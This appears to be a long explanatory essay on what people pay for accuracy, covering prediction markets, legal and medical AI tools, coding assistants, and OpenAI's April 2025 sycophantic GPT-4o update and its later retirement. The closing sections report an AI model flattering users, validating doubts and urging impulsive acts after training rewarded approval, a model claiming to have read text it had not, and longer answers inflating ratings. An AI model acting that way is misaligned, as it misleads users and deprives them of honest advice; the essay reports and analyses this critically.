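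Longshots appear to do less badly on Polymarket, but the result depends on the weighting. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers lost 19.3% of what they spent on contracts priced below 10 cents, although this estimate depended so heavily on a few large events that the true figure could be zero. The loss was 6.3% when they weighted each contract equally. When they grouped related contracts into events and weighted the events equally, longshots made a 4.1% profit. The longshot bias was clear in politics and crypto but absent in sport.

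Makers earn part of their profit from people's fondness for betting that something will happen. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades, some on questions about a single person or company and others on the wider economy or asset prices. Takers who bought Yes on questions about a single person or company overpaid at every price level. Makers earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract on these questions and 0.82 cents on the broader ones.

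Makers earn more on such questions even though some takers know the answer. In February 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and members bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30 cents before the contract settled at No. Someone who had bought 100 No contracts at 30 cents would have made $70 before fees, at the expense of whoever sold them. Bartlett and O'Hara find that makers more than recover such losses from optimistic takers who overpay.

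Optimists provide the subsidy that Whitaker and Mazlish thought was missing. Their losses keep makers in the market, and the makers' offers allow informed traders to profit by making the price more accurate. In the Bezos case, the public got a better forecast within days. That forecast was unimportant and came from a leak, but the same process can work for traders who have done honest research.

The most recent evidence on individual customers comes from a New York City Council inquiry into how prediction markets advertise. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes the inquiry's preliminary findings, published in November 2026, which include figures the Council obtained from Kalshi. Kalshi had about 484,000 individual accounts with addresses in the city. Between January and October they lost $52.5 million in total, an average of $108 each, which is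 more than a year of Ground News costs. That average includes winners and people who rarely trade, so the typical regular trader who lost money must have lost much more.

The 51,000 account holders aged 18 to 20 lost $8.9 million, an average of $175 each, compared with about $101 for older account holders. The younger group traded about 4% of the contracts but suffered 17% of the individual losses. In early December a judge temporarily barred New Yorkers under 21 from betting on sport through Kalshi, as Ramsay (2026) notes in *Early Addition*.

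Institutions with accounts in the city made large gains over the same period, $340 million according to a social media post that Gouker reproduces. If that figure is right, most of the money came from people outside New York, because it is more than six times what the city's individual users lost. According to the same post, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said in August that New Yorkers had won $200 million on the exchange. That could be true of the city as a whole even if most of its residents who trade are losing money.

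Profits on Polymarket are concentrated too. Hanania cites a Wall Street Journal analysis in which the top 0.1% of traders made 67% of the profits. He describes the winners as mostly bots, but a reader replied that an account that trades frequently isn't necessarily a bot, and that many of the biggest winners are people using their own judgement.

The advertising gives little sign that customers are buying accuracy. Polymarket's representatives told the Council about problems with a social media advertising programme that ran from January to June 2026. Some of the advertisements showed fictitious profits on a mock trading website. Novig, a newer exchange that lists only sport, hired the actress Sydney Sweeney and reported that first-time deposits rose 362% in the 30 days after the campaign began. Neither campaign gave customers who cared mainly about good forecasts a reason to respond.

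### How accurate the prices are

Kalshi's prices are informative despite all this. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, events with higher prices happened more often, roughly in line with the percentages that Kalshi displays. The average error shrank each day as the close approached, then dropped steeply on the last day. That last improvement is less useful than it looks, because a price of 99 cents an hour before the result is very accurate but comes too late to help anyone plan.

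Prices in busy markets are only somewhat less biased than in thin ones, even though traders have more to gain from correcting mistakes there. Bürgi and colleagues split contracts into five groups by total volume and measured the systematic error in final prices. They estimate that a 5-cent contract won about 2.8% of the time in the thinnest group and about 3.5% of the time in the busiest. The bias was therefore about a third smaller in the busiest group, which had nearly 200 times as much trading ($281,000 per contract on average, against $1,500).

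Thin markets did rather well on this test, but the test is limited. It can't detect errors that cancel out, such as prices too high on one question and too low on the next. Bürgi and colleagues also left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a wide gap between offers to buy and sell, where a single careless trade could move the price a long way. The results do suggest a simple correction, which is to read a 5% chance on Kalshi as more like 3%.

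Whether these markets beat other ways of forecasting is less clear. Metaculus, the poll-based site 538 and a play-money market all predicted the 2022 US midterms better than the real-money exchanges Polymarket and PredictIt. Whitaker and Mazlish took this as evidence that the markets were at best about as accurate as other good sources. In 2024, Kalshi gave Donald Trump a high chance of winning when most polls showed a toss-up. Trump won, but a single election can't establish which method is better. For economic data, Bartlett and O'Hara cite a study in which Kalshi's markets rivalled traditional forecasts.

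Much of the evidence on accuracy also predates the boom. More money and more professional traders may have made prices more accurate since then, and Bürgi and colleagues saw signs that the longshot bias was weaker in 2025. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite research on Polymarket that attributes gains in accuracy to a small group of consistently skilled traders. If so, accuracy depends less on how many other people trade than on whether they lose enough money to attract that group.

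### Selling the forecast itself

An exchange could try to charge the people who use its prices, but anyone who paid to see a price could easily pass it on, because it is a single number. Whitaker and Mazlish saw this as a serious obstacle. The exchanges also need to show their prices openly to attract traders.

Financial firms may still pay for a fast, reliable feed or a full history of past trades. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has invested $1 billion in Polymarket, and when it announced the investment in October 2025, it also agreed to distribute Polymarket's data to its clients. This is the clearest sign so far that someone expects to sell the forecasts. But data sales would need a great many customers to matter. If Kalshi earns nearly $5 billion a year from fees, data sales would have to bring in about $500 million to make up a tenth of its revenue.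 That would take 50,000 customers paying $10,000 each.

News organisations use the prices as well. CNN refers to them in its election coverage, which Hanania considers a great improvement on pundits' guesses. In December 2025, CNN announced a partnership with Kalshi. Such deals are weak evidence that news organisations will pay for accuracy, because the exchange also benefits when presenters read out its odds and viewers hear about a place to bet. Grigera Naón describes the coverage of the midterms as a wave of free marketing.

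Hedgers are another possible source of money. An importer who would lose $100,000 if a new tariff took effect could buy 100,000 contracts on the tariff, and the payout would cover the loss. If the price were 60 cents, this would cost $60,000 plus a fee of $1,680. The importer might accept a slightly unfavourable price in return for safety, as people do when they buy insurance, whereas gamblers accept one for excitement.

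Whitaker and Mazlish doubted that many such people exist. Where businesses want protection, banks have usually already created a product, and the most popular contracts on Kalshi in 2024 were about interest rates, which investors could trade elsewhere. Companies also tend to worry more about their sales or share price than about whether a law passes. Finance made up only 3.4% of the money on Polymarket, which fits their view, although some of the trading on politics may be hedging too. Large trading firms such as Citadel Securities had stayed off Kalshi as of April 2026, partly because they could not hedge the contracts they would hold.

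A government or charity that wanted a forecast could also sponsor a market by paying traders to take part. The sponsor would have to offer enough to interest many people at once, and Whitaker and Mazlish guessed that large firms would want the chance to earn millions. A team of superforecasters costs far less and explains its reasoning, and an AI forecaster is cheaper still. Sponsoring a market therefore makes sense mainly for questions whose answers depend on private knowledge that people will reveal only for profit.

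The exchanges themselves currently provide most of the visible sponsorship. Kalshi pays small daily sums to people who post offers in selected markets, and Polymarket shares part of its fees with people who post offers there. Polymarket also charges no fees for trades on geopolitics, which produce some of the forecasts with the most public value. It may want those markets for the attention they bring, or it may think that taking a cut of bets on wars would look bad.

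### Accuracy as a by-product

Very little of the exchanges' revenue seems to be payment for accuracy. Most of the trading is on sport, and hardly anyone needs to know the winner of a football match in advance except to bet on it. Businesses are most likely to want a forecast or a hedge in finance, technology and weather, which together made up about 5% of the money on Polymarket. Even there, many trades must be plain bets. Some people may trade to test their judgement against a price, which does use the market as an accuracy tool, but they can do that for free on Metaculus.

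Sharps, or skilled bettors, do care about accuracy because their profits depend on it. They pay for research and software to improve their accuracy, then use the exchange to profit from what they have learned. Novig's low fees have attracted sharps, who want the best odds available, but the fees do not seem to matter much to ordinary bettors.

The exchanges do earn money from overconfidence and the thrill of a bet. Overconfidence makes people less interested in fact-checks but more willing to trade on Kalshi. Someone who is sure that a 10-cent contract has a 20% chance of winning will buy it, and won't spend money on a tool that might show otherwise.

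The public still gets accurate forecasts on the questions that gamblers enjoy. Anyone can look up election odds, which losing bettors have paid for. But losses on one question don't make the forecasts on another more accurate, because skilled traders go where they can win money. Kalshi has listed about a million separate markets, not counting combos, and most attract little money. In the data from Bürgi and colleagues, people staked a median of $8,982 on each contract, so a trader who won 1% of that would make about $90.

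The arrangement also depends on the law. Kalshi's sports contracts face a case before the Supreme Court, and PitchBook's high valuation assumes that a loss would leave the company mostly unaffected. If courts or regulators ended sports trading, the exchanges would have to rely on revenue from other questions. At Kalshi's estimated take of 1.2%, all the trading on the 2026 midterms would have earned about $32 million, which Kalshi now seems to make in two and a half days. That might be enough to keep election markets open, since they are popular and cheap to run, but it would not pay for research into whether a new vaccine will work.

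## AI tools sold to lawyers, doctors and programmers

Skilled bettors pay for accuracy because being wrong soon costs them money. Some professionals are in a similar position. A lawyer who cites a case that does not exist risks a fine, a doctor's mistake can kill a patient, and a programmer's faulty code may not run. They and their employers should therefore be unusually willing to pay for accuracy. But the AI tools they use also save time, so it is hard to tell how much of what they pay is for accuracy.

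### Legal research

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis own the two best-known databases of American case law, Westlaw and Lexis, and both now sell AI assistants that draw on them. When a lawyer asks a question, the software searches the database for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, with instructions to answer from them and link each claim to its source. Both companies also track how later courts have treated each case, so the assistants can warn when a judgment is no longer good law.

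This method makes invented cases much less likely, but the search may still miss the most important case, or the model may cite a real case for something the court never said. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that the two companies' tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of test questions.

Later tests were more favourable to legal AI. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported that the assistant from the start-up Harvey scored 94.8% on questions about supplied documents, compared with 70.1% for lawyers. In its October 2025 test of legal research, ChatGPT and three specialised products were each about 80% accurate, while lawyers scored 71%. The specialised products cited more authoritative sources. That test did not cover Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis or Harvey, but it suggests that a firm paying extra for a legal product may gain more in the quality of the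 sources than in the accuracy of the answers.

Courts have made lawyers pay for errors that AI tools introduced into their briefs. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. In a 2025 dispute with the insurer State Farm, two law firms had to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which roughly nine of 27 citations were wrong. The lawyer who prepared the outline had used Google's Gemini and two Thomson Reuters products, so subscribing to specialised tools did not protect the firms. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 cases of invented material in court filings worldwide.

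These penalties give lawyers a strong reason to avoid fake citations, but a weaker reason to pay for accuracy in general. An opponent can expose a fake case by looking it up, but nobody may ever notice that a brief left out a precedent that would have won the case. Lawyers can also check citations themselves. Checking 20 citations at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, or $200 of time at $300 an hour. A tool with perfectly reliable citations would therefore save the lawyer at most $200 on that task for such a brief, however large the fine, and much of what the lawyer paid for the tool would be for saved time rather than accuracy.

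Harvey had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 3,000 customers in September 2026, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). That averages about $130,000 a year per customer, though large firms presumably pay far more than small ones. These figures don't show what customers are paying for, but Harvey's managers evidently think that reliability matters to the product. On the day Harvey raised its latest funding, it also announced the purchase of Guardrails AI, whose software checks the output of AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*).

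But firms are buying more than answers. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes Harvey as a platform and infrastructure, more than a legal chatbot. A firm that runs its work through such a platform may keep paying after a rival becomes more accurate, because switching would disrupt everyone. The partners who approve the purchase may also use it less than their junior colleagues. They can see that the firm has a modern system and that clients are impressed, but they may have little idea how often its answers are wrong.

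### A free tool for doctors

The most popular AI product in medicine, OpenEvidence, is free for any verified doctor in the United States. It answers clinical questions from medical journals and links to the articles it relies on. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* reports that doctors asked it 30 million questions in one month in spring 2026, and that more than half of the country's doctors used it regularly. NBC News put the share at about 65%, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*.

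OpenEvidence's money comes from drug and device companies, which buy short video advertisements matched to what a doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. The advertisements run during the five seconds or so that the doctor waits for an answer. Sacra's *OpenEvidence* estimates that revenue reached an annual rate of $300 million in July 2026, up from $150 million at the end of 2025 and $7.9 million at the end of 2024.

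The published figures for OpenEvidence's advertising are hard to reconcile. The company told the New York Times, in an article carried by the Miami Herald, that doctors see advertisements on only 5% of their questions. At 30 million questions a month, that is 1.5 million questions with advertising, so revenue of $300 million a year would mean about $17 per question. Yet Asplund's *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM* put the 2025 price at $70 to $150 per thousand views, or at most 15 cents each. At 15 cents each, even an advertisement on every question would bring in only $54 million a year. Prices may have risen steeply, doctors may see several advertisements while waiting for one answer, or some of the estimates may be wrong.

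A price of $17 per view would not be absurd, because some cancer drugs cost more than $100,000 a year, and a year's revenue from one additional patient would cover nearly 6,000 views. Few doctors would pay anything close to $17 per question themselves.

OpenEvidence's popularity therefore doesn't show how much doctors value accuracy. The older reference service UpToDate is better evidence because it charges about $500 per user, according to Asplund, and carries no advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* put UpToDate's revenue at about $595 million. Hospitals pay much of this, which shows that employers will buy a trusted reference work for their doctors. By comparison, if 65% of roughly a million American doctors use OpenEvidence, its advertisers pay about $460 a year for each doctor who uses it.

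The time saved could justify either sum on its own. The same figures imply that a typical user asks about 46 questions a month. If each answer saves two minutes and a doctor's time is worth $120 an hour, the tool saves over $2,000 worth of time a year, even if its answers are no better than those the doctor would have found by searching. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, has promoted it on similar grounds, claiming that a doctor would need nine hours a day to keep up with new evidence from the main journals and guidelines.

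In a poll by Sermo, a social network for doctors, 24% said that OpenEvidence saves time and 21% called it useful for supporting decisions. Neither answer is specifically about accuracy, since a tool can also support a decision by giving the doctor a reference to cite later. If the treatment goes badly, the doctor can show a court the guideline they followed, which may offer some legal protection. However, courts have not settled who is liable when an AI tool's suggestion is wrong.

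OpenEvidence is extending its free offer to employers. In December 2026 it began connecting its software to the patient records of any US hospital or practice without licence or integration fees, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System and Practice* (Pennic, 2026). It already had partnerships with more than 500 health systems and groups of doctors. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) suggests that the free offer could set the company apart in a crowded market.

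The offer is a test of demand. Hospitals that keep paying for UpToDate must think it gives them something OpenEvidence does not, such as better answers or freedom from advertising. If many cancel, either they never valued those things at $500 a user or they think the free product is just as good.

### Which medical tool is most accurate?

Hospitals that want the most accurate tool can consult several recent tests, but the tests disagree. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models did better. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. In the first part of the study, AI models judged the answers to 500 questions from public tests, which the models being compared may have seen in training. After reviewers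 objected, Oermann's team added 100 questions from real doctors and had doctors rate the answers.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system in order to build a competing product and the company had refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team followed the disclosure rules.

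Later the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence against newer general models and got the opposite result. Doctors read two answers to a question in their own specialty and said which was more accurate, without knowing which system had written each one. The share of comparisons OpenEvidence won was 24.7 percentage points higher than the share it lost. When only "much better" counted as a win, its lead fell to 9.6 points. The researchers have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company collected the data and paid the participants. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the survey.

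A third test, NOHARM, measured potential harm to patients. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that Ask, an assistant from the doctors' network Doximity, performed best. OpenEvidence objected that Doximity had been allowed a re-test.

| Test | Questions | Doctors' ratings | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann's team | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT system | 12 doctors at one institution | General models |
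| Feng and colleagues | 620, from OpenEvidence | 149 doctors in 36 states | OpenEvidence |
| NOHARM | 1,100 clinical cases | About 13,000 annotations | Doximity Ask |

The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. General models did better on questions people had asked ChatGPT, and OpenEvidence did better on questions doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Doctors probably take different problems to each. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Doctors who can use several tools for little or no money can choose between them for each question, which gives them more chances to act on differences in quality than a hospital with an annual contract has.

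But even specialists have trouble seeing those differences. In the study by Feng and colleagues, doctors who rated the same pair of answers were within one point of each other on a five-point scale only about three-quarters of the time, and much of that agreement would have arisen by chance. Every system was also rated more accurate than its rivals when its answer was longer. A company that trained its model on such ratings could raise its score by making answers longer.

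Showing doctors the citations also helped OpenEvidence, whose lead on accuracy was 35.7 points among doctors who saw them and 24.7 points among those who saw only the text. Citations are a legitimate reason to trust an answer, but they don't make the text more correct, and they may also have revealed which system wrote it.

It may still be reasonable to look for longer answers, because they have room to mention more tests and treatments. In the NOHARM test, 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a test or treatment that the AI should have included. A doctor can check an answer's statements by following their links, but this won't show what advice is missing.

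### What protects accuracy when advertisers pay

OpenEvidence makes money by selling advertisers access to doctors' attention, so it has to keep doctors coming back. If they caught it making serious mistakes, many would leave and its advertising revenue would fall. This explains why the company competes on accuracy without charging for it. In July 2026 it added a feature that grades the quality of the research behind an answer (Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). In September it announced that one of its models had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and offered three new models free to US clinicians (Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

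This protection works only for errors that doctors notice. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they open the cited sources only when a result surprises them. If a doctor suspects the wrong disease and the tool agrees, the answer is unsurprising and the doctor doesn't check it. If the tool correctly disagrees, the doctor reads the sources and may still reject the answer. So users check a tool less if it tends to agree with them, even when they are highly trained and strongly want to avoid harming patients.

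OpenEvidence can disagree with its users. Gizmodo's reporter gave it deliberately bad notes about a patient with a sudden, severe headache and asked it to confirm that they were fine. It replied that the notes raised serious safety concerns and that the patient might be bleeding around the brain. But the danger was obvious, so this was an easier test than a subtler mistake would have been.

Unlike a subscription business, one that sells advertising has an incentive to favour its advertisers' products in its answers. If an extra patient is worth $100,000 to a drug company, a favourable mention in an answer could be worth far more than a video ad beside it. OpenEvidence would be taking a great risk by selling such mentions, since doctors would abandon it if they found out. Bias would be harder to detect if the tool left out a cheaper drug or the option of no treatment, because this would look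 like any other omission. Researchers could look for such omissions by asking the same questions before, during and after a drug's advertising campaign and comparing which treatments the answers mention.

Doximity instead sells its assistant, Ask, to employers, including it in paid contracts with more than 150 health systems. Doctors check its output against the sources it cites. Ask's success in the NOHARM test suggests that hospitals can buy greater safety, but they are also paying for help with patient notes and paperwork. Doximity's quarterly revenue of $145.4 million covers all its products. That revenue grew by 5% over the year, while the estimated revenue of OpenEvidence, a free rival with a lower safety score, doubled in about seven months.

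Doctors chose OpenEvidence for themselves, at least at first. When executives at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, met the company in 2025, they learned that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. That is evidence that doctors find the product useful, which a firm-wide purchase would not be. It is weaker evidence of accuracy. OpenEvidence (2026) advertised that doctors in a Stanford–Harvard study chose it over every other AI chatbot combined, but popularity is not a measure of safety. Several researchers told Spichak that nobody yet has good evidence on whether any of these tools improves patients' health.

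### Code that fails its tests

Programmers learn of errors much sooner. When an assistant writes a new feature, the programmer can try to build the program at once, and the build fails if the code breaks the rules of the language. Automated tests then run the program on examples with known answers. If a function returns 11 when it should return 12, the programmer finds out within minutes. Many assistants will run the tests and fix the problem themselves.

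Frequent feedback lets users compare tools. The buyer in the earlier example would have needed about ten months of decisions to tell whether a tool helped. A programmer who makes 20 requests a day gets as many results in a week.

Programmers also have a practical reason to pay for accuracy, even if they don't care about truth for its own sake, because fewer mistakes save them time. Suppose one assistant fails on 15% of 400 requests a month and another on 10%. The better one avoids 20 failures. If each takes ten minutes to fix and the programmer's time costs $75 an hour, that saves $250 a month. In 2025, GitHub Copilot cost individuals $10 a month and its rival Cursor cost $20, so even a small difference in accuracy could justify the more expensive product. Cursor passed $1 billion in annualised revenue that November.

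The available data on switching fit this account fairly well. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed technical decision-makers in mid-2025 about the AI models behind their products. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 11% had changed supplier and 23% had done neither. Those who switched mostly did so for better performance, even though prices were falling. Within a month of its release, Claude Sonnet 4 made up 45% of use among Anthropic's customers. Menlo invests in Anthropic, but the finding that customers upgrade quickly and rarely change supplier does not obviously favour the company.

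So buyers switch to better tools quickly when they only have to select a newer model, but much more slowly when they have to sign a new contract. "Performance" also includes speed and the ability to handle longer tasks, so even these figures do not isolate accuracy. Programmers do not insist on tools they trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Programmers can use a tool they distrust because its work is easy to check.

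Programmers can still be wrong about whether a tool helps them. In an experiment published in July 2025, the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers, who worked on software they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement is more lasting evidence, because developers could see whether their code worked but not how long the same task would have taken without AI.

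A fall in accuracy can take weeks to identify. In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The company later said that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming assistant, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. Users complained, but Anthropic's tests did not detect the problem, and the company at first had trouble telling whether the complaints reflected more than ordinary variation in the answers.

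Tests also find only the errors that someone thought to test for. A program can pass all of them and still leak passwords or be hard to maintain, and the programmer may not discover these faults until long after choosing an assistant. With such errors, the programmer is in much the same position as a doctor who has a plausible answer but no time to read the sources.

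## The ChatGPT update that flattered users

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a business idea is good can't test the answer the way a programmer can test code. OpenAI judges such answers partly by whether people like them, which led it to release a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 that praised almost anything. The company withdrew that version within days, but a few months later users protested because they missed the warmth of an older model.

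That model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default since May 2024. OpenAI released an update to it to all users over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

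Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation to make it less flattering. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, from late March, a process that took about a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version. But that version was also better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

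### How a rating becomes a reward

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI then trains it on examples of ideal responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

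The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users haven't rated the responses that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to praise, the second model learns to score praise highly, and the chatbot learns to praise users.

Let a be a response's score on the other signals, u the approval it is likely to get from users, and λ the weight on that approval. The reward is then

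(1 − λ)a + λu.

As an invented example, suppose an honest critique of a weak business plan has a = 0.8 and u = 0.5, while a flattering reply has a = 0.5 and u = 0.9. If user approval has no weight, the critique scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, it is only slightly ahead, by 0.68 to 0.66. At 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

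OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to make the model more sycophantic. The new signal weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it does so in general. In the example, suppose the weight is 0.4 and memory helps the model tailor its praise, raising the flattering reply's u from 0.9 to 1. The flattering reply then scores 0.70 and beats the critique, although neither change would have been enough alone.

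A thumbs-down is useful because it often identifies a real mistake. But people usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, so the rating reflects all of the discomfort of being corrected (c in the earlier formula) and only the benefit they can foresee. The person with the weak business plan may not find out for a year that the critique was worth having.

### Why testing did not stop the release

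OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving each version to a small share of users and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

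The A/B tests were a poor check on flattery because they partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval will do well on ratings and preferences. Patterns of use, such as return visits, are a more independent measure, but people may come back for praise as well as for good advice.

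OpenAI says a few expert testers said that HH "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. The New York Times, however, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In both accounts, the managers who approved the release gave more weight to the favourable data.

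The testers who objected had no data of their own. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the tests a model had to pass before release did not measure it. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. If the testers could have shown a measured rise in sycophancy, they might have won the argument, or at least delayed the release.

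### GPT-4o goes and comes back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Its responses were less validating than GPT-4o's and challenged delusional thinking more. GPT-4o disappeared from most users' menus without advance notice (Willison, 2025).

Many users were furious. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some had treated the older models as therapists or friends. Others said the change had disrupted their work, and ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* describes threats to cancel subscriptions. Altman promised the next day that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying customers, but not for free users.

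GPT-5 launched with software that chose which version of the model should answer each question, and this software failed for part of the first day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the early complaints were therefore about bad answers rather than warmth.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

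Developers could still pay to use GPT-4o in their own software, but it differed slightly from the one in ChatGPT. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that the latest fixed version on offer dates from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025. On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the version that had been kept in line with ChatGPT's.

### How many people protested, and what they missed

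Few accounts joined the protest, but their posts were widely viewed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o in the nine days around the August change. They came from 381 accounts. Wu searched in all languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, or nearly 130,000 for each of those accounts. Yet people had viewed the posts 58 million times.

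Most people who miss a product never post about it, so usage is a better guide to how many missed GPT-4o. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users chose the model, that would be 800,000 people, though the true number was probably lower because not all weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day. OpenAI also estimated, from conversations after GPT-5's release, that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even these tiny shares would amount to a large number of people.

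The 0.1% figure also understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because only paying customers could choose it, and they had to select it from a menu. If we assume that one user in 20 paid, the same number of people would make up 2% of those who had the choice. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had picked, so GPT-4o no longer reliably provided what many of its admirers wanted. Even so, nearly everyone who had once used GPT-4o by default was using something else by January.

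Wu had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sort the posts by the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.3% |
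| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

The table has no category for agreement. Someone who enjoyed having their opinions confirmed would probably describe this as trust or warmth, just as subscribers to the one-sided newsletters rarely said they wanted confirmation. The table therefore can't separate people who liked a kind manner from people who liked hearing that they were right.

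Users' reasons varied. Lai found that about 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% a dependence on it for work. One person complained that using the new model was like meeting someone new. Another wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". The few posts that used words such as "forced" were over three times as likely as most others to talk about rights, so OpenAI might have faced less anger if it had left GPT-4o in the menu from the start.

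Some users thought that GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-5. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a writer who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction and found that it noticed irony and symbolism without prompting. The writer complained that GPT-5 had pretended to have read a story when it clearly had not. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, one person mourned "a friend of my heart" and another said that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

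*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction, not a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. That fits many of the posts, but not the ones about fiction and work. The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, users' loyalty to such a model is poor evidence that it serves them well.

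The protesters wanted back the version they had lost in August, which was milder than the April update and which many of them had used in one form or another for over a year. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier.

### What OpenAI changed

After the April episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also promised to treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to the impressions of expert testers. It would release some updates first to volunteers willing to give detailed feedback. Each of these measures would have strengthened the case against HH.

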